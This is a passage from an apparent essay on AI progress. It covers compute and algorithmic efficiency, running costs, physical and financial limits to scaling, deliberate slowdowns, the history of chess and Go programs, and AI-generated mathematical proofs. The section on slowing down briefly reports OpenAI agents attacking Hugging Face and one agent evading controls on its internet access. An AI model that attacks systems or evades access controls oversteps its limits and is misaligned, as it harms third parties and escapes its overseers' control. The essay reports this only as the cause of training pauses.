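Even the threefold figure may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models to measure each one's contribution. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others they surveyed added less than another tenfold. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain over the same years. Much of the difference disappeared when Gundlach's team compared methods at several scales. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, over its predecessor grew as compute increased.

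Suppose a new method needs only C^0.9 operations to match what an old one does with C. When the old method uses 10²⁰ operations, the new one needs 100 times fewer, and at 10²⁵ it needs about 316 times fewer. A researcher tracking frontier models would record a threefold gain in efficiency, even though the method hadn't changed. In that case, some of the gains credited to better algorithms come from using more compute, and they would slow if compute growth slowed.

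Ord's figure of twelvefold annual growth in compute and efficiency together is based on the threefold estimate for efficiency. Using 60 instead would give 240-fold growth, but 60 is a rate for catching up with the frontier and is weak evidence of how fast the frontier itself moves.

### Is it getting cheaper or dearer to run AI?

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, according to THE Journal's *Stanford 2025 AI Index Reports Surge in Adoption, Investment, and Global Impact* (2025). Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold.

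Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models on a set of tests has often risen. The testing company Artificial Analysis told TechCrunch in 2025 that it had spent about $2,767 evaluating OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on seven benchmarks, compared with $109 for the older GPT-4o. o1 cost more per token and wrote about eight times as many tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model writes 30 times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much.

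Ord emphasizes this second trend because the cost of longer reasoning must be paid for each use, whereas all users share the cost of pretraining. An AI agent that can do a day's work might then be too expensive to use. Epoch AI is more optimistic because the cost of any capability falls quickly after a model first achieves it.

Results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles with coloured grids, support Epoch AI's view. ARC Prize, which runs the test, estimated that an early version of o3 had scored 88% in late 2024 at about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly more at $11.64 a puzzle, roughly 390 times cheaper. Puzzles with short, checkable answers are probably among the easiest tasks to make cheaper, so the cost of long office projects may not fall as quickly. Both sides can still be right, because the best available performance can get more expensive every year while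 last year's best becomes affordable.

Prices are also an unreliable guide to what running a model costs the developer. Mowshowitz cites a SemiAnalysis calculation that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Ultra allows $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 use at Anthropic's metered rates, but only $2,460 worth of Claude Fable 5.2 use. Anthropic may be losing money on its heaviest subscribers or charging metered customers far more than its costs, but we can't tell which from these figures.

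### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³¹ | 5,000 to 2.5 million |
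| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4, would probably be feasible. That is 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, developers would reach that size in about 2029. On these numbers, it can keep growing at this rate for a few more years before reaching a physical limit.

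Power is the tightest of these limits. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw between four and 16 gigawatts, about four to 17 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Engineers know how to build that much generating capacity, but they need communities to accept it. In early November 2026 US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin (2026) in the *Stanford AI100 report*. Developers could build elsewhere or spread a run across several sites, but both take time.

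The total capacity of AI chips is growing fast, but the rate depends on the workload. Epoch AI estimates, reported in the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), that the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold so far grew 2.6-fold at 8-bit arithmetic between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because that work also depends on memory and on the links between chips, which Nvidia's Blackwell generation improved a great deal. The 4.6-fold figure is theoretical, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, one Blackwell system delivered about half the predicted output.

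Epoch AI expects growth to slow. In its model, moving from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300 multiplied each chip's capacity to run agents by eight, but moving to the VR200 will multiply it by only about 2.2. Training faces a limit too. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year while the combined peak speed of the world's AI chips grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of those chips must rise about 1.7-fold a year. Even if that share started at 1%, the run would need every AI chip in the world in under nine years.

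Text could run short sooner. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for quality and repeated use, and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. Developers would have to fill the gap with images, video or model-written text, or train less efficiently on smaller datasets. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage but needs a supply of checkable tasks.

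Lenders may become unwilling to finance more AI spending before any of this happens. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, Világgazdaság reports. The giant cloud companies accounted for $279 billion of it, more than two and a half times what they borrowed in all of 2025. In three months, the extra interest investors demand for the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. That increase would add $557 million a year to CoreWeave's interest payments on $10 billion of new debt. OpenAI may burn through $45 billion this year, about 80% more than it had forecast. Companies with strong profits elsewhere can keep building for longer, so if credit tightened, spending would probably become concentrated among them before it stopped.

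*AI Goes Mainstream*, the November 2026 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. But it warns that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The AI100 expert panel, which reports every five years, expects reasoning, smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more from now on.

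Constantin's headline described this as scaling "running out of road", which goes further than the panel did. The panel's final takeaway, in Smith's list, is that the past five years were unprecedented and the next five should surprise us as much if the pace continues. Progress can be fast even as developers change what they use their compute for. The panel's points about data and cost are well supported, but OpenAI's steep fall in perplexity during 2026 makes it hard to argue that pretraining gains had already stopped.

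### Slowing down by choice

Developers can also pause work even when they have plenty of chips and money. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent evaded controls on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training and tool use for its most capable models. The interruption was short enough that by early December Mowshowitz called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

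Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 study of compute and now runs Anthropic, called for a general slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that safety work needed time to keep up and added that "progress will still seem fast". His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company used the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, while smaller research projects continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes him as saying that the company would extend the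 delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the run's original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It does accept that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

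A six-week delay is small relative to the long-run trend. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a model released six weeks late has about 16% less compute than the trend predicts for its release date. Anthropic could make up the difference with a larger training run, since chips keep arriving while it waits. Mathur reports that Amodei nonetheless considers the delay substantial, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

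A wait repeated with each new model could have a more lasting effect. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help build more powerful ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at every leading developer. Such a rule would lengthen each generation in which AI helps build its successor, so progress from that help would be slower for as long as the rule applied.

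## How chess and Go programs improved with computing power

Chess and Go programs have a public record going back decades, while modern language models have a short history and their developers keep many of the inputs secret. The programs' results against each other and against people show how strong they are. From this record, we can see how much extra compute has improved the programs, and whether a breakthrough can improve them faster than extra compute does.

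### Games that computers can solve

Chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, and their rules prevent a game from going on forever. In principle, a computer could therefore find the result of perfect play by backward induction, which means working back from finished games to the opening. At each step, a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and otherwise a draw. According to lecture notes from the University of Alberta, this method would settle any Go position given enough time and memory, but it is infeasible on boards of 8×8 or larger.

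*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three kinds of solution to a game. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play but no way of achieving it. For example, the first player can always win at Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, but nobody knows how to do so on large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the start of the game. A strong solution gives the result of perfect play from every position that can arise.

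Schaeffer's team began work on checkers in 1989 and by 2007 had weakly solved it, proving that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They worked backward to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached that database. The forward search covered only about 10¹⁴ of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions, because a proof needs just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Faster computers cut the time needed to compute the eight-piece part of the database from seven years on the first attempt to one month in 2001.

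In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claims to have weakly solved Othello by searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, and to have shown that perfect play also leads to a draw. He describes the result as "just above the criteria" because his program still needs a lot of computation to find the right move in some positions. He published the code and data so others can check the proof.

| Game | Possible positions | Status |
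|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Weakly solved: draw |
| Othello | About 10²⁸ | Claimed weak solution: draw |
| Chess | About 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | Unsolved, except for endgames with few pieces |
| Go (19×19) | About 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Unsolved, except on small boards |

The chess figure comes from *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025). Tromp drew two million random positions from a set that contains every legal one, and he and other programmers worked out that about 5.5% of the set was legal. The exact number for Go has 171 digits and appears in full in Tromp's *The Number of Legal Go Positions*. The method for counting Go positions comes from *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016).

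If a game has N positions, the checkers and Othello searches each covered very roughly N^(2/3) of them. By the same rule, a proof for chess would need to cover about 6 × 10²⁹ positions. That would take around half a million years on a billion 3-gigahertz processor cores searching as fast as Takizawa's. Two games are weak evidence for a rule, but for Go it gives 10¹¹³ positions, and no plausible correction would make that search feasible.

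Chess programmers have also made progress by working backward from the end of the game. Volunteers have completed free tables of perfect play for every position with up to seven of the 32 pieces that start a game, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess announced, in *Op1*, 63 tebibytes of tables for many eight-piece positions. Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated that computing the full eight-piece set would take about three years with 150 large hard disks, but another programmer thought his estimate of the time per table was far too low.

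A program can play far better than any human without having solved the game. Chinook, the checkers program from Schaeffer's group, was much stronger than all human players by 1996, eleven years before checkers was solved. The gap between playing well and solving the game is even greater in Go. Van der Werf and Winands (2009) report that the largest square board with a published proof was 5×5, where Black wins the whole board. Van der Werf also solved boards of up to 30 points, including 5×6. Solving 6×6 was still a research goal in *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki (雙活) in the Game of Go (圍棋)* (Müller, 2024), eight years after a program beat one of the world's best players on the full board.

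### How Elo ratings measure strength

An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from results. If player A is rated d points above player B, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 points, E = 1 / (1 + 0.316) = 0.76, so A should score about 76 points in 100 games. With a lead of 400 points, A should score about 91. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds, E / (1 − E), by ten. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale, like the logarithm of the time horizon. A rising straight line on a rating chart means a player's odds against a fixed opponent are growing exponentially.

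Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any human, 2882, in 2014. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the leading program, Stockfish, a rating of 3547 in July 2021. Under the Elo formula, that 665-point gap means Carlsen at his best would score about two points in 100 games against Stockfish. The next version, Stockfish 14, was rated 3745 on a different list, which the post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* used as its reference. Most of the difference between the two Stockfish ratings probably comes from the lists, since ratings are comparable only among players who share a pool of opponents. The top programs rarely play people under normal conditions, so the size of their lead over humans is approximate.

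### What more computing power buys

A chess program searches a tree of possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. If each side has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead produces 10,000 positions and looking six ahead produces a million. Each further level multiplies the work, so when computer speed doubles at regular intervals, search depth increases by only a fixed amount each time. The standard method, alpha-beta search, skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. At best, it cuts the number of positions from b^d to b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves available and d is the depth. In that case, with 36 moves available, searching one more level takes six times the work instead of 36 times.

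In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made versions of his chess program Belle play each other to test the value of searching one level deeper. The versions differed only in search depth, so better programming could not explain the results. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), citing a book by David Levy and Monty Newborn, reports that each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Levy and Newborn estimated that one more level takes about six times the speed, so Belle gained roughly 257 points for each tenfold increase in speed. Above 2,000, about the strength of the best programs in 1980, the gain per level shrank.

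Four decades later, Neil Thompson and colleagues estimated how much ratings rose with computing power, using data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs since 1990. The table puts their results on the same scale as the earlier estimates. The last column is the expected score against an identical program with half the computing power.

| Estimate | Points per doubling | Points per tenfold increase | Score against half the compute |
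|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, ratings of 1,400 to 2,000 | 77 | 257 | 61% |
| Designers of IBM's Deep Blue | 60 | 200 | 59% |
| Thompson and colleagues, chess | 73 | 242 | 60% |
| Thompson and colleagues, Go | 74 | 246 | 60% |
| Go programs of about 2008, middle of their range (Grace) | About 100 | About 330 | 64% |

These estimates agree surprisingly well, given that they come from experiments, engineers' planning figures and historical records. They all imply that a steady rise in ratings requires exponentially growing compute. Each year, chess programs used 38% more computing power and gained an average of 37.6 points. If compute had stopped growing, any further gains would have had to come from better programming. If it had grown by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, ratings would have risen more and more slowly.

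### Hardware or better programs?

Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. Grace attributes about half the progress in each game to hardware, though she calls the chess estimates very noisy. Methods and hardware improved over the same decades, so algorithms may have contributed more than the remaining 12% in chess. For example, if every decade brought ten times the compute, which added 120 points, and better methods, which added another 120, ratings plotted against compute would form an almost perfect line rising 240 points per tenfold increase. A regression on compute alone would then attribute the whole gain to hardware.

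Comparisons are more informative when they hold either the hardware or the programming fixed. Rybka 1.1 was the best chess program of 2006. In 2013 the top program running on the same number of processors, Komodo, was 256 points stronger. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, seven years of better programming had added as much strength as eleven times the compute would have. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match in 1997 to Deep Blue, a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* takes that match as the point when chess programs became superhuman.

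Grace mentions a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, faster processors would account for 30 of the 50 points a year that she found chess programs were gaining. This is a little more than half, which is close enough to her estimate given how uncertain both numbers are.

The effects of faster computers and better programs are particularly hard to separate when both change at once. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, nearly all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. The testers had just switched to much faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. At the same time, a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The top rating alone doesn't show how much each change contributed to the jump.

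### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go was much harder for computers. After each side has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and nearly 130,000 in Go, so the number of possible positions grows too quickly for a program to search far ahead. Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, according to Grace. Handicaps are measured in stones, the extra pieces that the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. Progress was uneven. In the Ing challenges, where programs with a head start played strong young teenagers, the handicap that a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not fall at all during a separate three-year period.

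In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search to Go. The method plays many quick simulated games from the current position, then concentrates on the moves that win most often, so it does not need hand-written rules for judging who is ahead. Programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a 9×9 board. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated each side's chance of winning. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 the next year.

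Part of this leap came from spending on more processors. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, because its chips were 100 times better and it had 75 times as many processors. If chips improve 100-fold in twenty years, they would have needed about nineteen more years to improve by another factor of 75.

But AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs was too big to be due to hardware alone. DeepMind reported that a version running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against them, which implies a lead of about 1,080 points. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a rival would have needed about 24,000 times as much to close the gap, and AlphaGo's hardware advantage was far smaller than that.

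AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. It learned only by playing against itself, and it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. During play it used four of Google's AI chips, compared with 48 for the earlier version. Its training, however, used more computing power than any other run in OpenAI's 2018 study. AlphaZero, announced later that year, applied the same approach to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. For chess, DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate practice games for about nine hours, work that would have taken one chip more than five years.

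AlphaGo broke the trend if we count only the computing power used during a game. If we also count training, some of the break seems to come from using far more computing power. We can't determine from the matches how much was due to the extra computing power and how much to the method, because older programs had no way to use that much training to play better.

The break in Go programs' progress is hard to see in the long-run average. The programs gained about 84 points a year from the 1970s on. Their computing power doubled every year after 1990, which accounts for about 74 points a year at 246 points per tenfold increase. These figures look like steady progress driven by hardware, but individual programs typically fall about 400 points above or below the fitted line, so a new method could add several hundred points without noticeably changing the line.

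### Scaling laws for self-taught programs

With AlphaZero's method, researchers could also run controlled experiments by training many versions of one program with different amounts of compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex and found that a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the games. Those two-to-one odds correspond to a lead of 120 Elo points, so a program with ten times the compute would lead by 400.

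Jones's result for Hex, a game with no draws, has a simple interpretation. If each program has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the program with the best strategy wins, then a program with twice its opponent's compute wins two times out of three. Jones presents this only as a suggestive coincidence. He also found no sudden jumps in performance as compute or board size grew, and trends from small boards predicted the results on larger boards that required much more compute.

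Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar patterns in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength followed a power law in the number of parameters and in training compute, with similar exponents for both games. They used these power laws to derive the best model size for a given amount of compute, much as Hoffmann's team did for language models with Chinchilla.

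If playing strength follows a power law in compute, Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and vice versa. In the Elo model, each player has a strength γ, and A beats B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). A player's rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ plus a constant, so if strength grows as compute to the power k, each tenfold increase in compute adds 400k points. Jones's result corresponds to k = 1, and the 242 points in chess correspond to k = 0.6. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such laws let a developer choose the best model size before training.

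The chess and Hex exponents are not closely comparable, because the chess exponent describes decades of different programs and the speed of their computers during play, while the Hex exponent describes one method and its training compute. In both cases, an exponential increase in compute produced steady gains in rating, with no sign that the gains sped up on their own.

### Draws near perfect play

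AlphaZero's victory in chess looks far less dramatic than AlphaGo Zero's in Go. In the 1,000-game match against Stockfish that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. Its score of 57.45% is equivalent to a lead of 52 Elo points, about one ordinary year of progress by Grace's figures. But if we ignore the draws, it won 96% of the games, which is equivalent to a lead of about 565 points.

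When perfect play leads to a draw, draws shrink the rating gap between two near-perfect players. Suppose a program makes a losing mistake in 10% of its games against a perfect opponent and draws the rest. The opponent scores 55%, which is a lead of 35 rating points. If the programmers cut the mistakes to 1%, the opponent scores 50.5% and leads by 3.5 points. That tenfold reduction gains the program only about 31 points. It can never gain more than another 3.5 against this opponent, so its progress would seem to have almost stopped on a rating chart.

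Checkers reached this stage first. The program Chinook drew all six games of its 1994 match against the champion Marion Tinsley before he withdrew because of illness. It then won one game, lost one and drew 18 against the grandmaster Don Lafferty, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved*. That even score gives a rating difference of zero, but the draws might only show that both players rarely made a losing mistake.

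Chess testers reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions that favor one side. They play each position twice, with the sides reversed. A 50,000-game test in the thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) compared Stockfish with and without tables of perfect play for positions with up to six pieces. The openings put one side ahead by about a pawn, but 45% of the games still ended in draws. The tables added about 1.3 points, which was within the margin of error. Stockfish may already play those endings almost perfectly, though time spent looking up positions could also have cancelled out some of the benefit.

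Some slowdowns on rating charts are real. Belle began gaining less from each extra level of search at around 2,000 points. That is more than 1,500 points below today's programs, so it was still far from perfect play. Grace found the same pattern in Go programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, with each doubling of computing power adding fewer points than the last. Draws cannot explain this, because they are very rare in Go under the usual scoring. A few years later, AlphaGo showed that Go programs still had much room to improve.

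## What success at fixed games shows about general ability

Chess and Go programs overtook every human player without becoming useful for much else. Sceptics draw a general argument from this:

1. Chess and Go have fixed rules, a clear goal and unlimited cheap practice.
2. The programs owe much of their success to these features.
3. Most human work has none of them.
4. Mastery of such games is therefore weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

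The conclusion is only about evidence. Someone who accepts it can still expect AGI soon for other reasons.

### Where the argument comes from

In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to treating every improvement in a program as a step along one continuous path to human intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the main obstacle was common sense, the background knowledge people use to tell which facts matter in a situation. In a board game, the rules settle in advance which facts matter.

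In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies about AI, the first of which is treating success at a narrow task as progress toward general intelligence. She also argued that people misjudge which tasks are hard. DeepMind's researchers had called Go one of the most challenging domains, but Mitchell replied that it may be challenging for people, while other games are easier for people and harder for AI. She took the example of charades from the psychologist Gary Marcus. Children can play it, but it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people know.

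François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made the argument more exact in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task counts towards a system's intelligence in proportion to

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before training, and experience is the relevant information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that experience prepared the system for. The full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs and averages over many tasks.

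On this definition, a developer can increase a system's skill without increasing its intelligence, by building in more knowledge or giving it more practice. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Chollet's own example was OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Members of the public found ways to beat it within days, though OpenAI reported that it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games.

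Marcus pointed out in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AlphaGo Zero's designers had supplied the rules, the tree search and a network structure suited to a board, although DeepMind had presented the system as learning without human knowledge. DeepMind partly answered him with MuZero, which learned its own model of how chess, Go and Atari games work. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games, but it still needed millions of practice games with a clear score.

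Skill matters to anyone asking what machines will be able to do, regardless of how developers obtained it. Chollet's definition is more useful for explaining why a system's skill at one task may not carry over to another it wasn't trained on.

### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

The best experimental support for the sceptics comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

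The attacker played Go poorly enough that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until shortly before its capture, when it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

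By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97% score against KataGo means a lead of about 600 points, so the attacker should have easily beaten every human player. But a single rating per player cannot describe a circle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats humans, and humans beat the attacker. KataGo's rating was a fair summary of its results against ordinary opponents, but a poor guide to how well it would play in positions that those opponents never created.

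Defences helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested a version of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, another trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a program built on a different kind of network. These resisted some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 78% to 91% of games against them, mostly with variations on the ring. Longer search made the original attack succeed less often but did not stop it.

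A sceptic can fairly conclude that KataGo had not learned a general concept of when stones are safe, even after tens of millions of games. But the weakness went unnoticed for years, until researchers found it by training a program against KataGo's network. People have blind spots too, and nobody has searched for them this thoroughly. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about reliability than about the pace of progress.

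### Language models at the chessboard

Chess is a different test for general language models, because nobody built them mainly to play it. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a knockout tournament for eight of them. The models received the position as text and had no chess engine or other tools. A model that failed to produce a legal move after several attempts lost the game, and Kimi K2 lost all four of its games this way. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800, both far below a strong club player's rating.

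*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models under easier conditions, letting them ask to see the board and a list of legal moves. Many still struggled to beat an opponent that moved at random, often because they failed to follow the instructions for submitting a move. The best, a version of o3, earned an estimated rating of about 760. In February 2026 Google announced that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess leaderboard, but that ranking comes from games between models and doesn't show how they compare with human players.

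The weakness lay in what the models had been trained on. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer on ten million games annotated by Stockfish, and it reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. This is what Chollet's argument predicts. A developer can train a model to play chess well, but general models in 2025 did not gain that skill from their general training. These results predate the models that produced the proofs of autumn 2026, so they are a poor guide to how well the newest models play. In ordinary use, a model with access to a computer could also run Stockfish.

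### Turning proof into a game

The main reply to the sceptics is that methods developed for games now work elsewhere. Mathematics was a natural place to try them because proving a statement can be set up as a game. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a position is the list of statements left to prove, a move is a step of reasoning, and the player wins when no statements remain. A small program called the kernel checks each step against basic logical axioms (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*), so it can referee every practice attempt.

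A system learning to prove theorems has no opponent to practise against, so its developers need a stock of problems. For AlphaProof, DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and used the same kind of reinforcement learning as AlphaZero, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). For hard problems, AlphaProof generated millions of similar ones and trained on those. AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

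A perfect checker makes even an unreliable solver useful. Suppose a system proves a theorem in 1% of independent attempts. In 500 attempts it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will identify any correct proof. Without a checker, someone who picked one of the 500 attempts at random would be right only 1% of the time.

Programming allows similar checks because a computer can run code and time it. DeepMind's AlphaDev, described by Mankowitz and colleagues in 2023, treated each machine instruction as a move. It found faster routines for sorting short lists, which programmers added to a standard C++ library. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, has a language model write many candidate programs, keeps the best and repeats the process thousands of times. Dong-A Ilbo reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved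 on some.

General models then caught up with the specialists. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score by solving five of the six Olympiad problems without working in Lean. Weeks later, however, general models made illegal moves in the Kaggle chess tournament.

Even so, The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* reports that Tao, a leading mathematician, thought in June 2025 that language models could not tell when a proof had taken a wrong turn. AlphaZero, in his view, had developed a feel for good and bad positions. If language models gained a similar sense, he suggested, they could break a hard problem into promising smaller ones.

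### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company had written its results in Lean. Mathematicians were still somewhat sceptical, partly because of allegations that OpenAI had relied on other researchers' work more than it acknowledged. According to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, the BBC found in December that mathematicians had less confidence in the Navier–Stokes solution than in the later Riemann proof.

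In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. She identified its main innovation as a new way of constructing codes and explained the construction in a three-hour lecture.

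In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up a certain class of problems. The startup had used an internal Claude model. Aaronson believes the proof because Lean accepted it and human experts have understood it. Four of them have already written an exposition. He thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves within some years.

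The Riemann hypothesis was far more famous. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood cases, the zeta function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as possible. Claude had failed to settle the question in an earlier attempt, but Anthropic says that attempt produced a smaller result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean.

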